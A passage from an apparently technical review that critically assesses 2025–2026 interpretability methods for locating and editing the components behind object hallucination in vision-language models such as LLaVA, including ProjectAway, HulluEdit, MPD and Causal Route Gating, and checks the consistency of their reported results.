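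Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, retrained the located heads instead of scaling them. They looked for heads whose attention to the image drops around hallucinated words, removed these candidates one at a time, and kept the 32 whose removal most affected the probability of those words. They then trained a small set of added weights on these heads to favor human captions over the model's own hallucinated ones. They also lower the scores of object words during generation whenever the 32 heads give less than 8% of their attention to the image.

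On 400 COCO photographs, the two mechanisms together reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions with a false object from 37.0% to 23.0%. Sandhu and colleagues also ran a control that IRI lacks, retraining the same number of random heads in the same layers. On a separate set of 200 photographs, 40.0% of captions contained a false object after the random heads were retrained, the same as without retraining, compared with 10.0% for the chosen heads. This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters, although retraining the chosen heads worked far less well in the main test, where 26.5% of captions still had a false object without the second mechanism.

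Much of the improvement may come from shorter captions. In the main test, captions shrank from 61 words to 30, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. The human captions used for training were short, so the model learned to write short ones. Limiting all captions to 64 tokens narrowed the gap in false objects to 28.0% for the original model against 21.5% for the edited one. Even with that limit, the edited model's captions were little more than half as long as the original's.

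## Removing an object from the image representations

An editor can also try to remove a false object from the image tokens instead of strengthening the evidence for real ones. Jiang and colleagues presented one such edit, ProjectAway, at ICLR 2025. They read the image tokens with the logit lens, use the readings to decide which objects in a caption are false, and subtract those objects from the image tokens. The model then captions the image again.

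### Reading objects from the image tokens

From the logit-lens readings at all image tokens and layers, Jiang and colleagues take the highest probability that an object's name reaches, and call it the internal confidence:

$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\ \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,h_i^l\big)_o$$

Here $o$ is the object's name, $i$ indexes the image tokens, and $l$ indexes the layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, $c_o$ is the highest of 18,432 values, one for each of the 576 image tokens in each of the 32 layers. If the vocabulary splits a name into several pieces, $c_o$ is based on the most probable piece, which adds noise when other words share that piece.

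In one example, InstructBLIP described a black cat on a red chair and also mentioned a table and a cup. The internal confidence was 95% for the cat, 88% for the chair, 4% for the table and 0.1% for the cup. Jiang and colleagues treat anything below 20% in this model as a hallucination, so their method would remove the table and the cup. General words can score too low even when the object is in the image. The tokens covering a person, for example, may decode to "skier" or "doctor", which leaves little probability for "person".

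The table gives the AUROC for separating real from hallucinated objects in captions. The later test is from *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven detectors on 5,000 COCO photographs.

| Signal | InstructBLIP, original test | LLaVA-1.5-7B, original test | InstructBLIP, later test | LLaVA-1.5-7B, later test |
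|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.881 | 0.786 |
| Probability of the word when the model writes it | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.811 | 0.724 |
| Position of the word in the caption | – | – | 0.885 | 0.834 |

Internal confidence did better than the output probability in both tests, but its advantage fell from 21–28 points to 6 or 7. The two teams calculated the output probability slightly differently, which might explain part of the change. A word's position in the caption did at least as well as internal confidence without using the picture, because false objects tend to come late. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, internal confidence scored only 0.691, compared with 0.739 for position.

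Internal confidence does at least depend on the image. When Chen and colleagues replaced the image with a plain grey one and kept the caption, the performance of internal confidence in LLaVA-1.5-13B fell to chance or below, while that of attention-based detectors hardly changed. When they asked the model to describe the least obvious objects first, so that false objects came earlier, position lost its advantage and internal confidence did better than the attention-based detectors.

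They also used the grey image to separate two kinds of error. If the model still predicted the false object without the picture, they attributed the error to language. Detectors that read internal signals found these errors much better than detectors that use output probabilities, but had no general advantage on errors that depended on the picture. This is a problem for an edit that relies on internal confidence. If the encoder turns a shadow into something that resembles a mouse, "mouse" may score highly at the image tokens for the shadow, in which case the edit would not remove it.

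The same lens readings can also help locate real objects that the model recognises. Jiang and colleagues had LLaVA name the main object in an ImageNet photograph, then marked the patches where the name scored above a threshold. The overlap between the marked area and the object's true area (intersection divided by union) averaged 54.3%, compared with 39.3% for a map of LLaVA's attention and 53.6% for a method that uses the attention heads of the CLIP encoder. ProjectAway doesn't use the lens maps, however, and edits every image token.

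### How the subtraction works

To get a vector for "mouse", Jiang and colleagues run the word through the language model and take the hidden state of its last token at one chosen layer. They then compare this vector, $t$, with the hidden state $k$ of each image token at another chosen layer. If the dot product $k \cdot t$ is positive, they subtract a multiple of $t$:

$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\,t$$

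If it is zero or negative, they leave the token unchanged. The strength $\alpha$ determines how much they subtract.

Suppose $k = (3, 1)$ and $t = (2, 0)$. Then $k \cdot t = 6$ and $\lVert t \rVert^2 = 4$, so the edit subtracts $1.5\alpha t = (3\alpha, 0)$.

| Strength | Edited token |
|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) |
| 1.5, used for InstructBLIP | (−1.5, 1) |
| 3.5, used for LLaVA | (−7.5, 1) |

At strength 1, the edit removes the token's entire component in the direction of "mouse", which is what erasing normally means. The setting for LLaVA reverses that component and makes it 2.5 times its original size, so the edited tokens contain a strong signal against "mouse".

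Such a strong edit could also damage related objects. If the vector for "laptop" were $(1, 1)$, its dot product with the token would be 4 before the edit, 1 after an edit at strength 1, and −6.5 after an edit at the LLaVA setting. The severity of the damage depends on how much the word vectors overlap in a real model.

### When human labels identify the false objects

In their first experiments, Jiang and colleagues used COCO's human labels to identify which objects in a caption were false. This is an ideal case, because a user doesn't have these labels. They captioned 5,000 photographs, then removed objects one at a time or all together. The last two columns give the CHAIR scores when objects were removed together.

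| Objects removed | Model | Gone when removed singly | Gone when removed together | False object mentions | Captions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | InstructBLIP | – | – | 15.0% | 54.1% |
| None | LLaVA-1.5-7B | – | – | 14.6% | 51.1% |
| Hallucinated | InstructBLIP | 83.3% | 74.3% | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Hallucinated | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0% | 72.8% | 11.2% | 35.5% |
| Real | InstructBLIP | 16.2% | 15.0% | 17.3% | 58.3% |
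| Real | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.9% | 8.3% | 15.2% | 52.4% |

Hallucinated objects usually disappeared from the caption, while real ones usually stayed. Jiang and colleagues infer from this that the image tokens represent hallucinated objects more weakly than real ones.

The total number of false objects fell much less than these removal rates suggest, because the model often added new ones when it rewrote the caption. LLaVA's captions contained 4,372 false objects before the edit and 3,348 afterwards, a drop of 23%. If 72.8% of the original false objects disappeared, only about 1,190 remained, so roughly 2,160 of the 3,348 were new. InstructBLIP's total fell by 41%, from 4,545 to 2,672, and by the same calculation about 1,500 of the remaining false objects were new.

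The edit can change a description substantially. Before the edit, InstructBLIP described boats and people in an aerial view of a coast. Afterward, it mentioned neither and described several parked or moving cars instead. The number of real objects mentioned hardly changed overall, rising from 15,053 to 15,061 in LLaVA and from 14,178 to 14,189 in InstructBLIP, so the gain did not come from describing less of the picture.

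### When the model has to find them itself

The more realistic experiments used internal confidence to choose which objects to remove, with a threshold of 20% for InstructBLIP and 10% for LLaVA. These thresholds also select some real objects, which Jiang and colleagues accepted because real objects are harder to remove. They tested 500 photographs from COCO's validation set.

| Method | False objects, InstructBLIP | Captions with a false object, InstructBLIP | False objects, LLaVA | Captions with a false object, LLaVA |
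|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 512 | 57.0% | 532 | 49.2% |
| Beam search | 564 | 53.4% | 583 | 52.4% |
| OPERA | 472 | 45.6% | 462 | 44.8% |
| ProjectAway | 419 | 43.8% | 444 | 42.0% |

The paper appears to have swapped the headings of its two CHAIR columns for this experiment. The larger score is for captions, as in the paper's other results.

Beam search develops several candidate captions at once and keeps the most probable. It is the natural baseline for ProjectAway, which also used it. Compared with beam search alone, ProjectAway reduced the number of false objects by 25.7% in InstructBLIP and 23.8% in LLaVA. Compared with greedy decoding, the reductions were 18% and 17%. In LLaVA, ProjectAway produced only 18 fewer false objects than OPERA across 500 captions, a difference that may be due to chance.

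For LLaVA, false objects fell by about as much as with human labels, but for InstructBLIP they fell by much less, 26% instead of 41%. Choosing the right objects therefore seems to be a larger obstacle in InstructBLIP, although the two experiments used different photographs.

Jiang and colleagues also tested two newer models, editing layer 24 in both. The share of captions with a false object fell from 23.8% to 17.2% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 9.2% to 6.6% in Cambrian-1. The paper reports identical recall before and after the edit, 63.12% in one model and 53.28% in the other. That is surprising for an edit that changes captions, so the claim that real objects were unaffected in these models needs checking.

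### How the layers were chosen

ProjectAway edits the image tokens at one layer and takes the word's vector from another. Jiang and colleagues chose both layers by trial and error on 500 training photographs whose captions contained at least one hallucination. For LLaVA they tried all 1,089 pairs, counting the input to the first layer as a layer. They ruled out any pair that reduced the number of real objects mentioned in the captions, then chose the one that removed the most false objects.

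In LLaVA, editing layer 19 with a word vector from layer 21 worked best, reducing false objects by 25.7%, and many pairs of middle layers worked. In InstructBLIP, the best pair was layers 1 and 2, which reduced false objects by 38.5%, but most other pairs made the model omit real objects. Jiang and colleagues don't know why the models differ. They suggest that training may bring LLaVA's image tokens closer to words, because its language model was updated during training while InstructBLIP's was frozen.

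They chose the strength in a similar way. As the strength increased, more of the targeted objects disappeared, but very high values produced nonsense captions with neither real nor false objects. They settled on a value that caused no loss of real objects.

LLaVA's reduction was 23.8% on the separate validation photographs, close to the 25.7% from the search, so luck in the search seems to have contributed little.

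These choices did not depend on causal tracing. The logit lens showed that object names are readable at the image tokens, and the search showed which settings change captions. In causal traces of yes/no questions, most of the transfer from image to text happens before layer 19. But when LLaVA names an object in a caption, its attention to the image is highest in layers 20 to 27, so this edit changes the image tokens just before the model attends to them most.

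### Erasing the object or discouraging the word

In Jiang and colleagues' explanation, a hallucinated mouse has a weak representation in the image tokens, and the edit erases it. The edit may instead add a signal to the image tokens that suppresses the word "mouse" when the model writes the caption. The model would then leave the word out whether or not the tokens had represented a mouse.

The difference between real and hallucinated objects fits both explanations, because a weak representation is easier to erase and a word with little visual support is easier to discourage. The high strength makes the second explanation more plausible, since a strength of 1 would already remove the component completely. The low internal confidence of the objects the method selects also makes it more plausible, because there may be little to erase.

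An experimenter could separate the object from the word by taking a picture with a real mouse, increasing the strength of the removal until the caption omits the mouse, and asking questions that depend on only one of the two.

| Question after the edit | If the edit erased the object | If the edit discouraged the word |
|---|---|---|
| How many things are on the desk? | The model leaves out the mouse | The model still counts the mouse |
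| What colour is the device beside the laptop? | The model can't answer reliably | The model gives the right colour |
| What small rodent do cats often chase? | The model answers "mouse" | The model avoids "mouse" |

The comparison should include a penalty on the logit of "mouse", strong enough to remove the word from the caption as often as the edit does. If the penalty has the same effects on all three questions, there is no reason to think editing the image tokens removed anything more than a word. Repeating the test at strength 1 would also show whether the reversal is necessary. Jiang and colleagues report no such test.

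### Later edits

Three methods from 2026 also remove unsupported content, but they change something other than the image tokens. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang and colleagues, August 2026) changes the picture and the output scores. *HulluEdit* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) changes the hidden state from which the model predicts the next word. MPD, the method in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), changes the model's weights.

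| Method | What it changes | What it tries to remove | LLaVA-1.5-7B captions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens consistency check | Image patches or output scores | Objects that the attended patches don't support | 49.8% → 26.8% |
| HulluEdit | Final-layer state of the current text token | Directions common in the earlier text | 20.4% → 13.0% |
| MPD | Weights in layers 16 to 32 | Directions typical of false descriptions | 20.4% → 12.8% |

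The starting points differ mainly because HulluEdit and MPD limited captions to 64 tokens, so these results don't show which method is best.

Wang and colleagues argue that internal confidence tests only whether an object might be somewhere in the picture. A high reading at a patch the model ignores can make a false object seem real. Their detector avoids this by decoding only the most attended image tokens. It treats a word as an object if more than 15% of the word's attention goes to the image in layers 20 to 27. It then accepts the object if a decoded word is similar enough in meaning, so "vehicle" supports "car". Its F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for internal confidence on the same captions.

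When a false object survives the covering of those patches, their second remedy mixes two sets of word scores:

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{lens}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{masked}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{lens}}$ is the logit-lens score at the most attended token, $\ell_{\text{masked}}$ is the model's ordinary score with the patches covered, and a smaller $\alpha$ gives the lens more influence. Unlike ProjectAway, this method promotes what the lens detects in the image as well as removing doubtful evidence. It is modestly better than existing methods. With PAI, which amplifies attention to the image, 29.8% of LLaVA's captions still contained a false object, and on Qwen2-VL-7B the rates for the two methods were 24.7% and 24.0%.

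HulluEdit does not need to know which object is false. At each word, Lin and colleagues find the eight main directions in the image tokens at layer 26, giving more weight to tokens that resemble the current hidden state. They treat these directions as visual evidence. They then find five directions that are common in the preceding text and at right angles to the visual ones, and treat them as language habit. This splits the final hidden state into a visual part, a habit part and a remainder, and the edit shrinks the last two:

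$$h' = h_U + \frac{h_P}{1+\lambda_n+\lambda_p} + \frac{h_R}{1+\lambda_n}$$

Suppose the visual part $h_U$, the habit part $h_P$ and the remainder $h_R$ have lengths 3, 2 and 4, and the strengths are $\lambda_n = 0.25$ and $\lambda_p = 0.75$. These strengths change the lengths to 3, 1 and 3.2, which raises the visual part's share of the squared length from 31% to 44%. Both strengths depend on the hidden state, with $\lambda_n$ increasing when the visual share is low and $\lambda_p$ increasing when the habit share is high.

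Lin and colleagues prove that the edit leaves the visual part unchanged. But this preserves whatever the image tokens contain, including a false mouse if a shadow has already produced mouse-like tokens. The remainder may also contain useful information. On the MME benchmark, the score for recognising whether objects exist rose from 181.67 to 195.00, while the score for counting fell from 118.33 to 105.00. Lin and colleagues suggest that counting got worse because the edit shrinks details about number.

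On adversarial POPE, HulluEdit raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 77.6% to 82.5%. The published accuracy and F1 imply that the model wrongly answered "Yes" to about 23% of questions about absent objects, down from 31%, and correctly answered "Yes" to about 88% of questions about present objects, up from 86%. The gain therefore did not come only from answering "No" more often. But the edited model still scored below the 83.6% that Yin and colleagues measured for the unedited model on COCO images.

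HulluEdit's success depends on when it edits. It normally acts only when the visual share is low or the habit share is high. When Lin and colleagues applied it at every word, 22.9% of captions contained a false object, more than without any edit. They also tested different layers for finding the visual directions, and 19.7% of captions contained a false object with layer 20, 13.0% with layer 26 and 13.8% with layer 30. As with ProjectAway, they chose the layer by comparing results, not by tracing.

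MPD makes a permanent edit, so it adds no work when the model answers. Zhu and colleagues start with pairs of texts about the same picture, one faithful and one containing hallucinations, and average each text's hidden states at every layer. They remove from the hallucinated states everything that lies in the main directions of the faithful ones. What is left should be specific to hallucination. They then select the weight vectors $w$ most similar to these leftover directions and project them away:

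$$w' = w - HH^{\top}w$$

The columns of $H$ are the leftover directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The edit resembles ProjectAway at strength 1, but applied to weights instead of image tokens. An earlier method, Nullu, projects all the weights in its chosen layers, which Zhu and colleagues argue damages the model's general ability. With MPD, 12.8% of LLaVA's captions contained a false object, compared with 15.2% with Nullu. GPT-4V also rated the MPD-edited model's answers as more detailed than the original model's.

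The POPE results are harder to use because the published precision, recall and F1 are consistent with each other for mPLUG-Owl2 but not for LLaVA-1.5. With mPLUG-Owl2 on the adversarial split, MPD raised the share of real objects found from 89.1% to 91.6% and lowered false "Yes" answers from about 44% to 41%, but the edited model still says that about two in five absent objects are present.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the range of layers they edited. Editing only layers 30 to 32 left 20.1% of LLaVA's captions with a false object, almost the same as no edit. The share fell steadily as the edit started earlier, to 15.0% when it started at layer 24 and 12.8% when it started at layer 16. Widening the range also changes more weights, so the comparison can't show whether the earlier layers are especially important or whether editing more of the model has a larger effect.

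## Suppressing the components that favour the absent object

It is also possible to weaken the components that push the model towards an absent object, without changing the image tokens. Finding these components requires studying wrong answers, which most studies that traced recognised objects excluded. Four studies from 2026 looked for these components using yes/no questions, misleading prompts and captions.

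### Sorting components by right and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues traced five models on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions each, adding noise to the image tokens and restoring one attention or MLP block at a time. They kept blocks whose average effect differed between questions the model had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong, provided the difference was statistically significant and larger than 0.3 standard deviations. They called blocks with a larger effect on correct answers grounding components, and blocks with a larger effect on wrong answers hallucination components.

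| Model | Layers | Grounding components | Hallucination components | Stated hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 14 | 12 | 13.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 32 | 18 | 30 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 40 | 11 | 20 | 15.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28 | 21 | 6 | 12.6% |
| InternVL3-14B | 48 | 29 | 16 | 13.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are organised alike, with hallucination components in the early layers and at both ends of the network, and grounding components in the middle and late layers. The evidence for this is weak. They found no significant difference between any of six pairs of models, but with so few components their test could easily have missed one. The models hardly resembled each other layer by layer, with correlations between −0.33 and 0.24. The three strongest hallucination components were in the last tenth of Qwen3-VL, between 18% and 49%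 of the way through Llama-3.2-Vision, and in the first third of InternVL3-14B. Even the two InternVL3 models were no more alike than models from different families.

The trace probably counted missed objects as hallucinations too, although the paper describes the wrong answers as "Yes" answers about absent objects. The reported hallucination rates are all within two points of the models' overall error rates in a later test, which include missed objects. LLaVA's rate of false "Yes" answers in that test was only 5.0%, and missed objects made up about three quarters of its errors.

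### What the sign of an effect means

The main finding about the grounding components is that their effects change sign depending on whether the model answered correctly. Restoring one of them moved the logits towards the right answer when the model had been correct, by 0.13 to 1.59 on average, depending on the model, but away from the right answer when it had been wrong, by 0.07 to 1.08. Liu and colleagues infer that these components come to represent the false answer during a hallucination.

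Much of this change follows from the method, because restoring a clean activation tends to pull the model back towards its clean answer. Suppose two pictures contain no mouse. In the clean run, the model favours "No" by 2 logits for the first and "Yes" by 2 for the second, and noise reduces both margins to zero. A component that carries a quarter of the picture's influence then scores +0.5 on the first question and −0.5 on the second, although its role is the same in both. The selection rule increases the contrast, because grounding components are defined as those with a larger effect on correct answers.

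The scores of the hallucination components are harder to reconcile with their name, which implies that they drive false answers. Restoring them moved four of the five models slightly towards the right answer when the models had answered wrongly, and all five slightly away from it when they had answered correctly. The logit lens results are consistent with the first finding, since the layers containing these components raised the right answer's lead on wrong answers in every model. The components seem to push against whichever answer the model prefers, like the late MLP blocks in McGrath and colleagues' text model.

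Liu and colleagues also report that both groups are highly redundant. The effect of restoring a whole group was between 0.07 and 0.69 times the sum of the absolute effects of restoring its components separately, with an average of 0.32. Overlapping information would give a low ratio, but so would effects that cancel. For example, three independent components with effects of +1, +1 and −1 have a joint effect of 1 and absolute effects that sum to 3, so the ratio is 0.33 without any overlap. On correct answers, between 17% and 39% of the grounding components' effects were negative, so cancellation must account for part of the result.

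### Fewer false objects, more missed ones

To test whether the hallucination components matter, Liu and colleagues multiplied the components' outputs by a fixed factor while the model answered new questions. They chose the factor using 100 questions, half of them about absent objects. They report that this cut false "Yes" answers by 40% to 76% while lowering accuracy by at most two points. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy and false "Yes" rate, assuming that half the test questions are about absent objects, as in POPE as a whole.

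| Model | Edit | False "Yes" answers | Relative reduction | Change in accuracy | Real objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | All 12 × 0.25 | 8.4% → 4.0% | 52% | −1.0 | 84.8% → 78.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Strongest 10 × 0.5 | 5.0% → 3.0% | 40% | 0.0 | 82.0% → 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | All 20 × 0.5 | 18.4% → 4.4% | 76% | −0.2 | 88.0% → 73.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | All 6 × 0.5 | 15.6% → 5.6% | 64% | −2.0 | 92.4% → 78.4% |
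| InternVL3-14B | All 16 × 0.5 | 15.5% → 9.0% | 42% | −0.3 | 91.5% → 84.5% |

In every model, the edit removed at least as many correct "Yes" answers as false ones. Llama-3.2-Vision had the most impressive reduction in false "Yes" answers, at 14.0 points, but the share of real objects it found fell by 14.4 points. Subtracting a constant from the "Yes" logit produces the same kind of trade-off. Liu and colleagues' way of choosing the factor encourages this trade-off, because they took the setting with the fewest false "Yes" answers among those that lowered accuracy by no more than two points.

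The test results for Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B may also include the 100 questions used for tuning. Liu and colleagues describe the test as 400 questions that they had not used for tuning, but the percentages for these three models are impossible with 400 questions and fit 500 exactly.

For LLaVA, the numbers are too small to show much. If 200 of its 400 questions concerned absent objects, the drop from 5.0% to 3.0% is a change from ten false answers to six. Even if no other answers changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Suppressing only the three or five strongest components raised the rate to 6.5%, which is surprising if they are the main cause. Suppressing all 30 lowered it to 1.5%, but accuracy fell by nine points and the model found only about 60% of the real objects.

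### What the controls add

Liu and colleagues compared the edit with three others. The first scaled an equal number of randomly chosen components by the same factor. The second removed the direction between the average activation on wrong answers and the average on correct ones from each hallucination component. The third was inference-time intervention (ITI), which trains a probe on each attention head, then shifts the heads with the most accurate probes along their probes' directions. The table gives the change in the false "Yes" rate in percentage points.

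| Model | Hallucination components scaled | Random components scaled | One direction removed | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.4 | +1.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | −2.0 | – | – | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −14.0 | +7.2 | +1.0 | −7.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | −10.0 | +0.7 | +1.5 | −11.0 |
| InternVL3-14B | −6.5 | – | – | −0.5 |

The random control shows that the choice of components matters, at least in three models. It doesn't show that the chosen components respond to the absent object, since they could simply have more influence over whether the model answers "Yes" or "No".

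Liu and colleagues argue from the single-direction results that the hallucination signal has several dimensions. They support this with the finding that the main direction accounts for only 45% to 69% of the variation in a component's activations on wrong answers. The comparison between ITI and scaling is less clear than they suggest, because ITI did slightly better in InternVL3-8B.

ITI's behaviour in that model also shows how easily a shift along a direction linked to hallucination can make the model favour "Yes" or "No" in general. Without an edit, the model said "Yes" to 47 of 50 real objects and 10 of 50 absent ones. A strong shift one way changed these numbers to 49 and 37, and an equally strong shift the other way to 39 and 3. The setting that Liu and colleagues selected looked better on these 100 questions, at 45 and 3. On the held-out questions, however, it reduced false "Yes" answers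 by 11 points but also reduced the share of real objects found by about 13 points.

As a last control, they suppressed the grounding components. Removing these completely reduced accuracy to about 50% in all five models, which they describe as a double dissociation between the two groups. But this compares removing one group completely with suppressing the other only partially. When they halved the grounding components in InternVL3-14B, accuracy on the 100 tuning questions rose from 87% to 89%, and false "Yes" answers to the 50 questions about absent objects fell from 20% to 8%. Halving its hallucination components had a smaller relative effect in the main test. The fall in false "Yes" answers is only from ten to four, but it makes the contrast between the two groups less clear. In Llama-3.2-Vision, halving the grounding components instead raised false "Yes" answers from 26% to 32%.

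The edit also transferred unevenly to AMBER, where Liu and colleagues kept the components and factors they had chosen on POPE. These are the relative reductions in false "Yes" answers:

| Model | Existence | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10% | 36% | Almost none |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 15% | 6% | Rose by 1.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 42% | 47% | 23% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15% | 39% | 17% |
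| InternVL3-14B | Almost none | Rose by 1.0 point | 3% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that false relations share a mechanism with false objects, while false attributes have a partly different one. However, they used only AMBER questions whose correct answer is "No", so a general shift towards "No" would count as an improvement on all three types. Also testing questions whose correct answer is "Yes" would show how much of the transfer comes from this shift.

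### Heads that copy a false number from the prompt

Some false objects come directly from the user's wording. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures whose objects the models had already counted correctly, then asked for descriptions in prompts that overstated the number. For example, they showed three waterlilies and wrote "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image". When a picture contained two to four objects, the models usually stated the true number. When it contained more than four, they repeated the false number in up to 80% to 90% of answers and described flowers that weren't there.

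To find the heads responsible, Rudman and colleagues took one head at a time and replaced its output at every token with its average output over all the tokens in the prompt. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the false number to the true one, then removed the highest-ranked few together. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

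| Model | Heads removed | False number, no edit | False number, random heads removed | False number, chosen heads removed | True number, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 10 | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3 | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 10 | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% → 70.9% |

These effects are much larger than those of random heads. Most of the changed answers became correct, but some became vaguer. The share of Qwen2-VL's answers that gave neither the false number nor the true one rose from 6% before the edit to 26% afterwards.

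Editing the heads also made the models less likely to accept false colours. This is a stronger test because Rudman and colleagues had chosen the heads using only prompts about the number of objects. Given a picture of a yellow banana and a prompt such as "Describe the purple banana", LLaVA-OneVision accepted the false colour in 99% of answers before the edit and 5% afterwards. The rate fell from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

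Many of the strongest heads are in the first layer. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share their top two heads and half of their top ten. These models have different image encoders but the same underlying language model, Qwen2, so the heads probably acquired this role before the language model was connected to an image encoder. Removing them may make the number in the user's claim unclear before the model has processed it properly, which would lead the model to rely on the picture instead.

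The side effects were mostly small. Accuracy on ordinary counting questions rose by 4.4 points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by about one point or less in the other two models. On MM-Vet, a test of varied visual skills, the largest loss was 1.7 points. When the models had to repeat a true sentence about the picture, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 100% to 96%. Removing three heads from Qwen2-VL corrected 67% of the false numbers, but removing ten corrected only 3%, apparently because the larger edit damaged its ability to write an answer at all.

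### Weakening only the text part of a head

Removing a whole head also removes any visual evidence it carries. Cheng and colleagues' Causal Route Gating avoids this by weakening only the part of a head's output that comes from text tokens. It reselects the heads for every word the model generates.

The method first needs a score $\ell$ for the current decision. For yes/no questions, this is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". For captions, it is the log-probability of the word the model is about to write. The effect of the visual part is how much $\ell$ falls when that part is switched off, and the text part has a matching effect. Measuring every head this way would take thousands of runs, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the effects from one gradient:

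$$\hat{\Delta}^{\text{vis}} = \langle G,\, O^{\text{vis}} \rangle \qquad \hat{\Delta}^{\text{txt}} = \langle G,\, O^{\text{txt}} \rangle$$

Here $G$ measures how sensitive $\ell$ is to the head's output. On 50 POPE questions, the estimates were compared with the effects of actually switching the components off. Both signs were correct for 87% of the heads tested.

The method intervenes only where the two signs differ. It ranks these heads by the share of their influence that comes from the picture,

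$$\text{VRI} = \frac{|\hat{\Delta}^{\text{vis}}|}{|\hat{\Delta}^{\text{vis}}| + |\hat{\Delta}^{\text{txt}}|}$$

and picks those with the lowest values. Suppose the picture contributes −0.2 to "Yes" for a missing mouse and the text contributes +0.8. The VRI is 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.2, so the head depends mostly on text. Because the text favours "Yes" against the picture, the method multiplies the text part by a factor between 0 and 0.5. In the reverse case, where the picture favours "Yes" and the text opposes it, the factor is between 0.5 and 1.

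This difference in strength biases answers to yes/no questions towards "No", because the method cuts textual support for "Yes" more than for "No". However, the results don't look like a simple shift towards "No". On adversarial POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 78.96% to 84.43%. The published F1 scores imply that it found 80% of real objects instead of 73%, and that false "Yes" answers fell from about 15% to 11.5% of questions about absent objects.

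The size of the gain is doubtful because the scores for the unedited model and the four competing methods match those in Li and colleagues' paper on IRI to two decimals. The scores in both papers probably come from the same earlier runs, whereas Cheng and colleagues say they used greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues measured 83.6% for the unedited model with greedy decoding, and the gain over that score is less than one point.

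Three of the nine POPE results for the method are also impossible on a balanced test. For example, the paper reports an accuracy of 88.40% and an F1 of 86.54% for LLaVA on the popular split, but that accuracy requires an F1 of at least 86.9%, even if the model never gives a false "Yes". Cheng and colleagues chose the range of layers on that same split and tuned two other settings separately for each benchmark.

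The caption results have fewer problems. The share of LLaVA's captions with a false object fell from 52.8% to 34.2%, while the share of real objects mentioned stayed at about 77% to 78% and the captions got slightly longer. This is almost the same result as IRI's, but this edit makes each word take 2.3 times as long to generate.

An ablation by Cheng and colleagues raises doubts about the explanation that text overrides the picture. They stopped weakening text that favours an answer against the picture, and acted only on heads where the text opposed an answer that the picture supported. With this change, 35.2% of captions contained a false object, only one percentage point more than with the full method. Acting on either kind of head seems to be enough, so the benefit may come from reducing the influence of text in general. Weakening the text part of random heads would test this, but the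 main experiments don't include that control.

### Heads linked to false objects in captions

Sandhu and colleagues used 200 COCO photographs to screen LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 attention heads for those that favour absent objects in its captions. The 32 heads they kept are spread over 19 of the model's 32 layers. Selecting only the top 16 gave almost identical results, so the other 16 added little.

The heads had passed an ablation test, but the paper doesn't report whether removing them raised or lowered the probability of false words, so the test doesn't show that they promote false objects. Retraining the heads doesn't show this either.

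SPIN, an earlier method run for comparison, suppresses attention heads that attend little to the image, choosing them again at each word. With captions limited to 64 tokens, 30.3% of captions contained a false object under SPIN, compared with 28.0% for the unedited model. With 128 tokens, the figures were 47.5% under SPIN and 51.3% for the unedited model. Low attention to the image therefore seems to be a poor guide to which heads to suppress, at least in this setup.

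Sandhu and colleagues cite their edit's growing advantage in longer captions as evidence that it doesn't reduce hallucinations simply by shortening captions. At 128 tokens, 21.5% of the edited model's captions contained a false object, a 58% relative reduction. But its captions averaged 44 words, compared with 84 for the original model, so length could still explain much of the gap.

The results at different token limits are also hard to reconcile. With the retrained heads alone, 26.5% of captions contained a false object at a limit of 80 tokens and 22.3% at 128. Under greedy decoding, which the baseline used, raising the limit can only add words to a caption. It can't lower this share, so something else must have differed between the runs.

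### Whether the sites agree

The four studies blame different parts of the model for different errors.

| Study | Error | What it holds responsible | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Wrong answers to yes/no questions | 6 to 30 attention and MLP blocks | Varies widely between models |
| Rudman and colleagues | Repeating a false number | 3 or 10 attention heads | About half in the first layer, most of the others in layers 8–17 |
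| Cheng and colleagues | Text and picture in conflict | The text part of some heads | Layers 8–19 worked best in LLaVA-1.5-7B |
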